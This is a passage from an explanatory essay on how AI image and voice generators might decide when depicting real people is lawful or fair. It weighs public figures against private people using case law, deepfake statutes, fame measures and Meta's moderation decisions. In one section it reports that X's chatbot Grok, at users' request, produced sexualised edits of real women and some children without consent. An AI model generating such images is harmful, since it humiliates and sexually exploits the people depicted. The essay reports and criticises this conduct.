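Judges developed the European criteria mainly for photographs of real events, and several of the criteria fit generated pictures badly. A generated picture involves no photographer, so courts can't examine how it was taken, and the harassment that troubled the judges in Caroline's case, such as photographing her with a long lens from a neighbouring house, is absent. But the publisher can't defend the picture as true, because the person never did what it shows.

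The case against extending the public-interest defence to invented scenes starts from the judgments, in which the press serves debate by giving people information about public matters. A realistic picture of a minister accepting an envelope of cash gives them false information, and this does more harm because corruption is important, so more people will care and act on it. The user can discuss the minister's actual record without inventing evidence. If a serious topic were enough to justify an invented scene, anyone could excuse any fake of a politician by choosing a serious accusation.

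But political cartoonists have always drawn scenes that never took place, and European law has a counterpart to *Hustler*. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered a painting that combined newspaper photographs of public figures' faces with painted naked bodies in sexual poses. One of those figures, a politician, had won an order against its exhibition. The court held by four votes to three that the order violated freedom of expression. It treated the painting as caricature because it was plainly not meant to depict reality. The painting was therefore protected even though the scene was invented and much cruder than most satire.

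A German case suggests that the limit might lie at alterations viewers would take as fact. A business magazine had illustrated an article about Deutsche Telekom with a montage of its chief executive, Ron Sommer, sitting on a crumbling letter T. Readers could tell that the scene was invented, but not that the magazine had also slightly stretched his face. The obvious invention was acceptable comment, but in 2005 the Constitutional Court found that the lower court had given too little weight to the hidden change, because viewers of a photograph assume that the person really looks like that.

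These two cases suggest that for most requests a public-interest reason can justify an invented scene if viewers will understand that it is invented, because the picture then expresses an opinion about the person. It rarely justifies a scene that viewers will mistake for a record of a real event. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction in its definition of deep fakes. Binker Cosen, Rothman and colleagues (2026) note in *Deepfakes* that the definition covers generated media that resemble existing people and would falsely appear authentic. It applies however famous the person is.

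Some realistic scenes are borderline cases. A documentary maker might want to reconstruct a meeting that witnesses described under oath, or a teacher might want to show a dead king signing a treaty. Both uses arguably serve public knowledge, provided that the picture stays labeled. Labels are often lost in screenshots, which is a reason for the picture itself to show, through its style or an obvious absurdity, that the scene is invented.

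### The four people again

The prime minister has the clearest role in public life, so the cartoon is as easy to justify here as under American law. The jet scene concerns a legitimate subject, since citizens may want to know how their leader travels and who pays. That interest would help a newspaper justify publishing a real photograph, but a realistic invention only misleads its readers. The cloned apology would also mislead people. A comic version in which the prime minister apologises to each pothole by name would not, because listeners would recognise the joke.

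As in American law, the mayor's office matters more than the mayor's fame. The cartoon of the mayor is as acceptable as the one of the prime minister, and the criterion on circulation may even favour it, because a joke for one town's residents reaches few people. The mayor couldn't use delisting to hide a true report of a corrupt jet trip, but that doesn't justify inventing such a trip in a realistic picture.

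X's case showed that an actor can be a public figure, and people in the region where the star's films are shown can best judge how famous the star is. The cartoon is gentle, but it has little connection to any public debate. A scene of the star boarding a jet would normally just satisfy curiosity about how the star lives. If the star campaigns against air travel, the scene would make a point, and a caricature could make it without looking like evidence. The fake apology would need to be as obviously exaggerated as the prime minister's.

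Privacy law protects the woman in the viral clip more than American defamation law does, where her private status would not help her against a harmless cartoon. She has no office or profession that bears on the clip, and she never sought attention. The Strasbourg court has recognised that publishing a photograph of an unknown person may intrude on them more than a written article would. All three requests therefore look hard to justify, including the cartoon, since whether she sleeps at work is a private matter. A user who wants to comment on parking enforcement could use a drawing of an angry driver and a parking attendant without giving the driver her face.

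## Likeness rights that do not depend on fame

The right of publicity is a legal right to control commercial use of one's name, image or voice. In much of the US it belongs to everyone, so a small-town mayor can object to appearing in an airline's advert just as a film star can. Many newer laws on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person's face or voice, also cover everyone. A developer that adopted only status-blind rules, which apply equally to public figures and private people, might hope to avoid deciding who is a public figure.

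### The split over commercial value

The American right of publicity grew out of two different complaints, as Rijo explains in *Explaining right of publicity* (2026). Abigail Roberson, who wasn't famous, objected to strangers using her portrait on 25,000 posters for a brand of flour. New York's highest court refused to help her in 1902, but after a public backlash the state passed a statute in 1903 that forbids using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

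The second complaint came from chewing gum companies. Baseball players were happy to appear on cards, but the companies that paid them wanted to keep competitors from using the same players' photographs. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), a federal appeals court held that players could license their photographs exclusively, and Judge Jerome Frank called this a "right of publicity". This right worked much more like property than privacy, and it was valuable because the players were well known.

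State laws still reflect both ideas. California's Civil Code section 3344, enacted in 1971, lets anyone sue a business that knowingly uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising or on products without consent. Claimants can recover their actual losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a California appeals court explained that legislators set the $750 minimum for ordinary people, because someone whose likeness has no market value would struggle to prove a loss.

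Pennsylvania's statute covers only people whose name or likeness has commercial value that they developed by investing time, effort and money. A film star qualifies. The woman in the viral clip probably doesn't, because she invested nothing in becoming known, even though a parking app company might pay to use her face. She could still try a privacy claim in Pennsylvania, but in California she could sue under the state's statute without showing that her face had any commercial value.

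A person's likeness can have commercial value without general fame. In 2011 Facebook users sued over adverts that showed their names and profile pictures to their friends, next to brands they had "liked". They argued that they were celebrities to their friends, and in *Fraley v. Facebook* Judge Lucy Koh let their section 3344 claim proceed, accepting that a friend's apparent endorsement could be worth money to an advertiser. Rijo reports a similar complaint from October 2026, when a TikTok creator in North Carolina sued a supplement seller for allegedly reusing her videos in at least 12 adverts.

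Section 3344 exempts news, public affairs and sports coverage, as well as political campaigns. It has no express exception for satire, so courts protect satire through the First Amendment. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), California's Supreme Court asked whether an artist had added enough to his drawing of the Three Stooges to make it more than a likeness. He lost because the charcoal portrait he had printed on T-shirts was a faithful one. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains. Under this test, a caricature on a mug would be safer than a photorealistic generated portrait, whether it showed the mayor or the film star.

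Fame can still affect whether anyone recognises the person. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over an advert that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board. Viewers knew the robot was meant to be her, even though it did not have her face. An unknown woman in the same wig would have had no claim, because the wig would not have reminded anybody of her.

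### Where the claim rests on reputation

English law has no general right to control one's image. A person whose picture appears in an advert can sue for passing off, a claim that judges developed to stop traders from selling their goods as someone else's. The claimant has to prove goodwill (a reputation that attracts customers), a misrepresentation, and resulting damage.

In *Irvine v. Talksport*, a radio station bought a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine holding a mobile phone, replaced the phone with a radio bearing the station's name, and sent the picture to potential advertisers. An image model can now make the same edit in seconds. Irvine won because he had a substantial reputation and a significant number of recipients would have thought that he endorsed the station. In 2003 the Court of Appeal raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, roughly the fee he would have demanded.

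*Fenty v. Arcadia* (2015) concerned a T-shirt that the fashion chain Topshop sold with a photograph of the singer Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty. Topshop had a licence from the photographer but not from her. The Court of Appeal repeated that celebrities have no general right to stop others from selling their image. Rihanna won her claim for passing off because Topshop had previously publicised its connections with her and the photograph came from one of her music video shoots, so fans were likely to think she had approved the shirt. If a shop sold the same shirt with the mayor's face, passing off would be of little use to the mayor, who has no business that customers could associate with it. The mayor would need another claim, perhaps under data protection law.

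Indian courts have built personality rights largely through cases brought by stars. In *Titan Industries v. Ramkumar Jewellers* (2012), a case about the actors Amitabh and Jaya Bachchan, the Delhi High Court described a celebrity as someone many people know or talk about. In 2023, after the actor Anil Kapoor sued over merchandise, ringtones and AI-generated pictures, the same court temporarily barred the use of his name, voice and image for commercial gain. It also protected his catchphrase, "jhakaas". The judge said that free speech still covers news, satire, parody and genuine criticism of well-known people.

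Courts can issue such orders quickly and make them very broad, sometimes covering unnamed defendants they have not heard. The orders suit a star who can show that strangers are exploiting a famous face. The film star known in one region could get one from a court there. The woman in the clip would probably have to rely on the constitutional right to privacy, which India's Supreme Court recognised in 2017, and on much less developed precedents.

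### Famous voices and anonymous ones

A likeness right that appears general can leave out most people when a voice is imitated. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Section 3344 did not cover the imitation because the voice in the commercial was not Midler's. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the appeals court allowed her a claim under judge-made law, but only for the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

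Californians could therefore sue over the commercial use of their own recorded voices, but they had to be famous to sue over an imitation. This gap matters more now that advertisers don't need to find a talented mimic and can use a voice model to imitate people no mimic would have studied.

The plaintiffs in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, were working voice actors whose voices were familiar to people who did not know their names. They had sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr. They alleged that the buyers worked for Lovo, a voice-generation company, and had misled them about how the recordings would be used. According to their suit, Lovo then sold clones of their voices to its customers under other names.

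In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the two actors' trademark claims, in part because Lovo was selling the voices as a product rather than using them to show who made or endorsed one. But he let them pursue a claim under New York's statute, which now covers voices too, and accepted that a digital clone can count as a person's voice. The ruling decided only which claims could proceed, not whether Lovo had done what they alleged. The actors were little known, and they had a better claim under this statute, which New York passed because of an unknown girl on a flour poster, than under trademark law.

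Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in force since July 2024, protects every individual's voice, whether a recording contains the real voice or a simulation. It also makes people liable for distributing technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission. The Act exempts news, commentary, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. It also exempts works that portray people as themselves, unless viewers would mistake the work for an authentic recording.

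Lovo's customers may have assumed that the company had the actors' consent. Relying on vague consent is now risky too. The law firm Lathrop GPM explains that California won't enforce some contract terms that let a replica replace a performer's work without reasonably specific disclosure of the use and a lawyer or union to represent the performer. A user who uploads a voice sample and tells the model "she signed a release" may therefore have permission only for a different use.

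### Replicas of anybody

The most ambitious American proposal would create one federal right for everyone. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version that the senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn offered as a substitute, gives each person the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A replica has to be highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person. It can be an entirely new scene, or a real recording that someone has altered so much that its fundamental character changes. A cartoon falls outside the definition, however cruel it is. (The right would also continue for a time after death.)

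Anyone who made a replica public knowing it was unauthorised would be liable, but a user who generated one and kept it private would not. A company would be liable for a product if the product's main purpose was to replicate specifically identified people without permission, if it had little other commercial use, or if the company promoted it for that purpose. This provision would not cover most general-purpose image models, so developers would still have to decide for themselves which likenesses to allow.

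The exceptions are broad. They cover replicas that are relevant to genuine news, public affairs or sports reports, and documentary or biographical portrayals that don't give the false impression of being authentic recordings. They also cover "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody consistent with the public interest. None applies to sexually explicit replicas. Disclosing that a replica is AI-generated, for example in a fake advert, would not be a defence.

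Fame still matters to one defence in the bill. Suppose a model invents a face for an advert and a real person happens to look just like it. The bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance only if the real person has not achieved "public recognition" or has a likeness without commercial value. The advertiser could use this defence against an unknown dentist, but not against a film star whose face sells products. The bill does not define public recognition, so a court might have to decide whether a regional film star who is famous abroad, or only in one immigrant community, has achieved it.

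Critics worry that platforms will remove lawful satire, as Mullin (2026) argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*. The bill partly supports this concern, because a platform can avoid liability by promptly removing material after a complaint, while the person who posted it must submit a notarised reply and accept the jurisdiction of a US court to contest the removal. Complainants face a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowing misrepresentation, which includes failing to consider the bill's exceptions in good faith. That should deter some bad complaints, but a satirist would first have to be willing to challenge the complaint.

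The bill is not law. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on 18 June 2026. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) notes that some senators still had doubts about its effect on legitimate speech, and that the bill would leave the ELVIS Act in place. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it through a procedure that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that his concerns included satire like The Onion's and the AI-generated images that Donald Trump shares.

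Denmark's government published a similar proposal in July 2025 as an amendment to its copyright act, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. The draft, whose wording may have changed since, would let anyone object when others publish realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. A separate provision would protect performers' performances from imitation. The exceptions cover caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of those in power, but not misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or important interests. As with the American bill, people would have the right whether or not they are famous, but anyone applying the exception for criticism of those in power has to know who holds power.

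### Sexual images, where fame gives no licence

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to make them appear undressed or in very little clothing. Some pictures showed children. The users targeted private women who had posted ordinary photos, as well as politicians and entertainers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, though it did not establish how many showed real people without their consent. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that this applied to all users.

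The images were wrong regardless of which of these women were public figures. The arguments for depicting public figures more freely don't apply here, because a politician's office gives citizens reasons to discuss her votes and spending, but no reason to see an invented picture of her body.

US federal law covers part of the problem. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senator Cruz, who sponsored the bill, had ordinary people in mind. In a speech in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024), he told the Senate about a high-school girl whose classmate had made and shared a fake image of her.

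The Act has no general exception for satire, but it allows some good-faith disclosures, such as those to police or for medical purposes. For an AI-generated image of an adult, the prosecution must also show that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern. A court might therefore consider the person's public role, although it is hard to imagine a fabricated sexual image that depicts a matter of public concern. Platforms need not consider this question before removing an image, because the takedown duty doesn't include the same condition.

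The EU went further and regulated the tools, a decision that Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links to the outrage over Grok. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The provision, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), applies to any identifiable person and contains no exception for news or satire. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

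General-purpose models can fall under the ban too. The agreement lawmakers reached in May covered systems sold without reasonable safety measures as well as those built for the purpose, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This fills a gap in earlier EU rules, which mostly addressed the spread of sexualised deepfakes on platforms, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had pointed out. Enforcement will take longer. People in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites as the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

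Even this rule doesn't forbid all sexual satire. A generated picture in the style of the Austrian painting in *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler* might fall outside the ban, because its painted naked bodies would not look realistic. That would depend on how the picture looked, whether or not the people in it were public figures.

### Candidates have their own rules

Election-deepfake laws do depend on a person's status, but that status is candidacy, which a system can check against an official list. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 guide from the law firm Wiley, describes a rapidly growing body of state law on candidate impersonation and political advertising, with examples from New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey.

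Candidacy doesn't depend on fame. The mayor becomes a candidate by standing for re-election, and the woman in the viral clip would become one if she ran for the town council. A prime minister who has retired from politics is not a candidate, however recognisable. Candidates also get extra protection from false depictions, although their public role makes it harder for them to win defamation cases.

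That extra protection conflicts with political satire. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advert that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris appear to mock her own presidential candidacy. California soon passed a law against materially deceptive election content, which covered candidates for 120 days before a vote and also protected election officials. It permitted satire only with a label, and Kohls said the required text was too large to fit on his video. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law that October and ruled in August 2025 that it violated the First Amendment. He also ruled against a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

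These rulings don't mean that every election-deepfake law is invalid. A narrower law against lying about where to vote, for instance, would restrict much less opinion. The rulings also don't prevent a private developer from refusing to clone candidates' voices. But they show that identifying who is a candidate doesn't settle the harder question of whether a video is deceptive or a joke.

### Can a developer avoid the question?

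Rules that ignore fame work well when the harm is much the same for everyone. A fake nude can humiliate a minister or a shop assistant, and a fake endorsement uses someone's face without payment and misleads buyers. A safety monitor that receives an uploaded face without a name can apply these rules without recognising anybody, so it can't misjudge whether someone is a public figure. The rules also protect people who would never think to join an opt-out list.

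A developer could extend this approach by requiring consent for every realistic depiction of a real person. The system would then refuse the invented jet scene for all four test people. It would not need information about a person's fame, but it would still need to recognize faces, because it can't check whether the person in an upload has consented without matching the face to whoever gave consent.

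The difficulty comes from exceptions. Suppose a user requests a realistic video in which someone solemnly promises to mend the roads by the year 3000. If the speaker is the prime minister, the video mocks the government's record. The same words in the same style from the user's neighbour have no evident public subject, and the video may be an attempt to make the neighbour look stupid. To decide whether the video is "bona fide" satire consistent with the public interest, a court or a model has to know whether the speaker is responsible for roads.

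A defender of status-blind rules can reply that the exceptions could also ignore status. A model could depict anyone in an obvious cartoon but require consent for a realistic scene. The replica laws already do roughly this, since they regulate realistic imitations and not cartoons. The rule is workable, and a small developer might reasonably prefer it if its model is bad at judging who is a public figure.

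But this rule makes mistakes in both directions. It would let users produce endless cartoons of the woman in the clip, who has done nothing to invite them, and it would refuse a parody like Kohls's, which was about a presidential candidate. The rule's simplicity may be worth some lost satire and some harm to private people, but it still ignores the difference between the prime minister and the neighbour.

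Under the exceptions, as in defamation and privacy law, the question is whether the picture comments on the person's public role, which is narrower than whether the person is famous. A developer can limit how often this question arises by having its system refuse sexual images and fake endorsements regardless of the person's status, and consider public role only when a request might be news, commentary or satire. If a user wanted the recorded apology in the prime minister's voice as an obvious parody, the system would consider the prime minister's public role. If the user wanted listeners to believe the apology was real, the system could refuse without knowing whose voice it was.

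## Fame limited to a place, a language or a community

Governments publish the names of officeholders, but there is no comparable list of famous people, so a system needs some measure of fame to deal with entertainers, athletes and online personalities. These people hold no office and are public figures mainly because so many strangers know them. The film star among the four test people is one of them, but is famous in only one region.

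### Famous to whom?

A usable definition of fame has to specify an audience. A person's fame in a group is the share of its members who would recognise them.

A test of fame has to measure whether people recognise what the picture will contain. Millions of people can know a woman's face from a viral clip, though few of them would recognise her name. It also makes sense not to count people who know the person privately, because otherwise a village schoolteacher would rank as more famous in the village than most ministers are in their country.

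Suppose that 80 per cent of people in the star's home region would recognise the star, but only 0.1 per cent of people in the world would. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so 0.1 per cent is 8.3 million, and the region can have at most about 10.4 million inhabitants. Say it has 10 million. Then 8 million of the people who know the star live there and 300,000 live elsewhere, many of them probably emigrants. With some invented figures for the other audiences, the star's fame looks like this:

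| Audience | Size | Would recognise the star | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star's home region | 10 million | 8 million | 80% |
| The star's whole country | 50 million | 8.1 million | 16% |
| The user's country, overseas | 40 million | 20,000 | 0.05% |
| An online group for emigrants from the region | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% |
| The world | 8.3 billion | 8.3 million | 0.1% |

Suppose a developer counts someone as a public figure if half the audience would recognise them, and an emigrant asks for a cartoon of a star to post in an online group. The star is a public figure if the system treats the group's members as the audience, but a private person if it uses the population of the user's country or the star's country, where fewer than half would recognise them.

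The user's country is the easiest audience to identify, because a service usually knows roughly where its users are, but it is also the least relevant. Two people could request the same picture of a regional star and get different answers because one of them had emigrated, and a picture made abroad could reach the star's region within seconds.

The likely viewers matter more because they are the people who would enjoy the joke or believe the fake. Judges in defamation cases can consider the audience because a newspaper's circulation is known, and the decision in *Gertz* depended partly on the lawyer's standing in his own community. But a model has only the user's word about who will see the picture, and anyone who receives it can pass it on.

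The remaining option is to judge fame by the person's own audience, which gives every user the same answer. This audience is better defined by the place, language or community in which the person became known than by the person's country, which is too crude, as the 16 per cent in the table shows. A realistic fake of the star would do most of its damage in the star's home region, wherever the user lived, and people there also have the most reason to joke about the star. A developer would do best to use this audience to decide who is a public figure, and to consider the likely viewers when judging whether a particular picture would deceive anyone.

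If fame were judged only by the share of an audience that knows a person, almost everyone would be famous in some small enough audience. The moderator of a forum with 500 members, for example, may be known to all of them. A developer could also set a minimum number, such as requiring that at least 100,000 people would recognise anyone who holds no office. But a minimum can't replace the share. If eight million people around the world remember the face of the woman in the clip, she is known to about as many people as the star, though perhaps to less than one per cent of the people in any country. Even a high share wouldn't settle her case, because the legal tests described earlier also depend on whether she has any public role.

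### Public office and follower counts

Polling firms measure how many people recognise leading politicians and celebrities, but nobody does this for most of the people a model might have to depict. Apart from what the model itself has learned about a person, a developer has to rely on facts it can look up, the simplest being public office and follower counts.

Under the *Bullying and Harassment* policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, someone is a public figure if they hold or are running for state or national office, have more than a million social media followers, or receive "substantial" news coverage. Meta removes fewer attacks on public figures than on private people because it wants to allow criticism of those in the news. The policy governs posts rather than image generation, but it sets a numerical threshold, which most legal tests lack.

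The mayor of the small town holds no state or national office and has far fewer than a million followers. Unless stories in the town's newspaper amount to substantial coverage, the mayor is a private adult under this policy. When private adults complain, Meta removes unwanted manipulated images and negative claims about their character or ability, except criminal allegations and business reviews. The mayor might therefore be able to have the cartoon about sleeping at work removed, even though it comments on how the mayor does the job.

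Meta's older rule would have covered the mayor. Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), a set of slides from a policy meeting, lists the earlier categories, which included anyone elected or appointed to a government position through a political process, anyone with 100,000 followers, and everyone employed to write or speak for a news organisation. The proposal in the slides was to raise the follower threshold to a million and limit the office category to state level and above. According to the slides, the company had no documented rationale for the figure of 100,000. The change would have better protected many minor influencers and reporters, but it would also have removed local officials, whose power over residents doesn't depend on their follower counts.

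A fixed follower threshold favours people from large countries. Meta's threshold of a million followers is less than 0.1 per cent of India's population. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so an actor followed by every Icelander would still need about 600,000 foreign followers to reach it. A developer could instead compare an account with others in the same language or country, but the count would still depend on who uses social media. A film star whose fans are mostly older may have fewer followers than a teenager who reviews trainers. People can also raise their counts by buying followers.

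### News coverage

Meta's published policy doesn't say how much news coverage is "substantial". Under the rule in force in 2020, a person counted as a public figure if a local news search found five or more items within two years that mentioned them in the title, subtitle or preview. The slides proposed counting only mentions in titles. Using a local search matters because a search of international news might find nothing about the mayor or the film star, but the town's newspaper probably names the mayor in a headline every few weeks.

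The same test would make the woman in the viral clip a public figure within days, if several news sites had found out her name. Meta has a middle category for cases like hers, "limited scope public figures", which covers people known mainly for activism or journalism and people who became famous involuntarily. The category resembles the limited-purpose public figure of US defamation law, but can include people who have never taken part in a controversy.

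As an involuntary public figure, the woman would still be protected against posts that sexualise her or compare her to an animal. But she could no longer have unwanted manipulated images removed on request, as a private adult can, because Meta extends that right to involuntary public figures only if they are minors. This seems the wrong way round, since hardly anyone would have thought of making such images of her before the clip.

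### Wikipedia's rules for little-known people

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued for two decades about who deserves an article, so an article's existence reflects human judgement as well as publicity. Under Wikipedia's guideline *Notability (people)*, national and state politicians are presumed to qualify, but local officials need significant press coverage. Actors generally need significant roles in several notable productions. The prime minister and the film star would easily qualify, but the mayor probably wouldn't.

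The woman in the clip would meet a further obstacle. In its May 2024 wording, Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons tells editors to avoid an article about someone when three conditions hold:

- reliable sources cover the person only in connection with a single event;
- the person is otherwise "low-profile", and likely to remain so;
- the event was not significant, or the person's role in it was minor or poorly documented.

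All three fit her if the clip shows only a quarrel over parking. By contrast, John Hinckley Jr., who tried to assassinate President Reagan, has an article because the event was significant and his role in it was large and well documented. The policy treats persistent coverage as a sign of significance, which helps to separate a lasting public matter from a busy week on social media. Wikipedia's essay on low-profile individuals, *Who is a low-profile individual*, adds that such a person has not sought public attention. (It explains the policy but has no official force.)

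Having an article does not make someone a public figure either. The policy has a separate section on people who are "relatively unknown", including those with their own articles. Editors should include only material relevant to what made these people notable, and take special care with anything that could damage their reputations. They should often leave a private person's name out of an article about an event if the name has not circulated widely. Editors may include a damaging allegation about a well-known public figure if it is relevant and several reliable sources have documented it. European courts draw a similar distinction in privacy cases.

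Page views help to distinguish obscure people from famous ones. Wikipedia publishes them for each language edition, so a system could find that the film star's article has many readers in the regional language and almost none in English. Raw counts would mislead, because some editions have far more readers than others. It would be fairer to rank the star against other actors in the same edition. An actor in the top one per cent of a small edition is famous to its readers, even if a forgotten English character actor gets more views.

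The language of a Wikipedia edition is only a rough guide to where its readers are. Page views for the Spanish edition combine readers in Mexico, Spain and Argentina, and many Indian and Nigerian readers use the English edition, so people famous in only one of these countries may be hard to pick out. China has blocked Wikipedia in every language since 2019, so a Chinese actor's page views come mostly from readers outside the country where the actor is best known.

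### What English Wikipedia leaves out

The English edition of Wikipedia has the most biographies, but a developer who checked only that edition would miss many notable people. For *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD*, Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues (2022) collected biographies from seven European-language editions, matched them to Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and checked the sources against one another. About a third of the 2.29 million people in the resulting database, roughly 745,000, had no article in English.

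The gap is especially wide for politicians, who often matter much more in one country than elsewhere. Among the politicians in the database who lived between 1400 and 2000, more than 85 per cent of the Germans, about 80 per cent of the French and more than 70 per cent of the Italians were missing from the English edition. Many of them are long dead, so the figures for current politicians may differ. Even so, a system that relied on the English edition would treat many people who had held power as unknown.

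People who are famous worldwide are much less likely to be missing. Of the 76,379 people with articles in at least 14 languages, 99.7 per cent had one in English. A developer that tested its lookup on international celebrities would therefore find almost no gaps. Local fame is more common in the database, where over half the people had a biography in only one of the seven editions.

Laouenan and colleagues also counted a larger, less carefully checked set of 4.68 million people. Adding the Japanese Wikipedia to the English and German ones added 179,466 people. The group they call "Southern and native" languages added only 4,249 people who had no article in any other language group. This number is more likely to reflect how few volunteers write for those editions than how few notable people speak the languages. A missing article is therefore weak evidence that someone is private, and it is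 weakest for people from places with little coverage of any kind.

The researchers scored notability on five measures: the number of language editions with an article on the person, the length of those articles, page views, the completeness of basic facts such as birth date, and the number of outside links. They ranked everyone on each measure and added up the results. The score suits the historical research they had in mind, but a regional film star would score low. Someone with an article in only one language ranks low on the number of editions, however many people read the article. The researchers also counted words only in the seven European editions, which they acknowledge leaves a Western bias, although they counted page views in every language.

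They warn that comparing two individuals' scores makes little sense because the score works best for describing large groups, but a model deciding on a likeness always has to judge an individual. Errors in basic facts were also more common for little-known people, at nearly 1 per cent compared with less than 0.3 per cent for the thousand most prominent. Both rates are low, but the mistakes fall mostly on the people about whom a system would have the least other information.

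### Two fake nudes and one set of headlines

News coverage can affect how well a rule protects someone, even when the rule applies to everybody. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, ruled on two AI-generated nudes in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). One resembled a public figure from India and the other a public figure from the United States.

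An Instagram account that shared only AI-made or altered pictures of Indian women posted the first image. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The system also closed the user's appeal, and the user then went to the Board. Meta decided that leaving the image up had been a mistake, and removed it, only when the Board took up the case.

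The image of the American woman showed a man groping her, and the caption named her. Someone had posted it before, and Meta's specialists had judged that it broke the rules and added it to a bank of forbidden images. When another user posted it in a Facebook group for AI creations, Meta's system matched it to the bank and removed it automatically, without needing a complaint. The user appealed, saying the picture was meant to entertain.

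Meta's ban on sexualised fakes covered both women equally. When the Board asked why only the American woman's image had gone into the bank, Meta answered that it had relied on media reports that the image was spreading. There had been no such "media signals" for the Indian woman's image. Meta added it to the bank after the Board asked.

In July 2024, the Board ruled that both posts had to come down. It also warned Meta not to rely too much on media reports as evidence, because they seldom exist for private people, who may have to find and report every copy of an image themselves. Here, the reports were about the spread of the image, not the woman's fame, but journalists are more likely to write about a fake of someone their readers know. The woman whose image had made the news was protected faster. It is unclear whether Indian outlets had ignored the other woman's image or Meta had missed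 their coverage.

A 2026 decision shows how much harder this can be for someone with no public profile. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerned an eight-second Instagram clip of a woman in a tight dress with her underwear briefly visible. A user reported it and later told the Board that it was an AI-made impersonation of a friend, who had already closed her account. Meta restricted the video to adults but left it up. It said it had no indication that she was "a real person", because she had not reported the video herself. The Board overturned Meta's decision and recommended that Meta let people choose friends or relatives who can report such images for them.

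Meta would almost certainly have known of a film star without a report from the star. A developer that adopts a status-blind rule therefore still has to check what evidence its system uses to enforce it. If the system identifies victims through news stories or by recognising famous faces, private people will get less protection than they are due under the policy.

### A public account is not a public person

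In July 2026, Meta briefly let its users generate pictures of anyone with a public Instagram account. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, the first image model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, in its AI assistant. Meta (2026) later said that users could @-mention a public account to have the model refer to it when making an image. The Next Web's *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model* described the tool as a way to make images of friends from their public posts.

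Users of Meta's AI image maker could tag any adult's public account, even if they were not friends with the account holder, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) notes that anyone who knew a username could generate that person's face without permission, and that the person would not be notified. The feature was on by default, so account holders who objected had to find the setting and turn it off.

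On 8 July, the day after the launch, the talent agency CAA said that nobody's likeness should be used without "clear, documented consent", as Ray (2026) reports in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*. The next day SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged its members and other Instagram users to opt out. The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) quotes the union as saying that anything less than a conspicuous opt-in was unacceptable. In Australia, the MP Allegra Spender opted out and publicly criticised the tool, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. It said it had meant to let people control whether others could use their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark".

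Meta's argument had some merit, even though the company retreated. People who post publicly know that strangers can see their photos, and anyone could already save one and upload it to an image model. Many users would also have made only harmless images, such as a picture of a friend riding a dinosaur.

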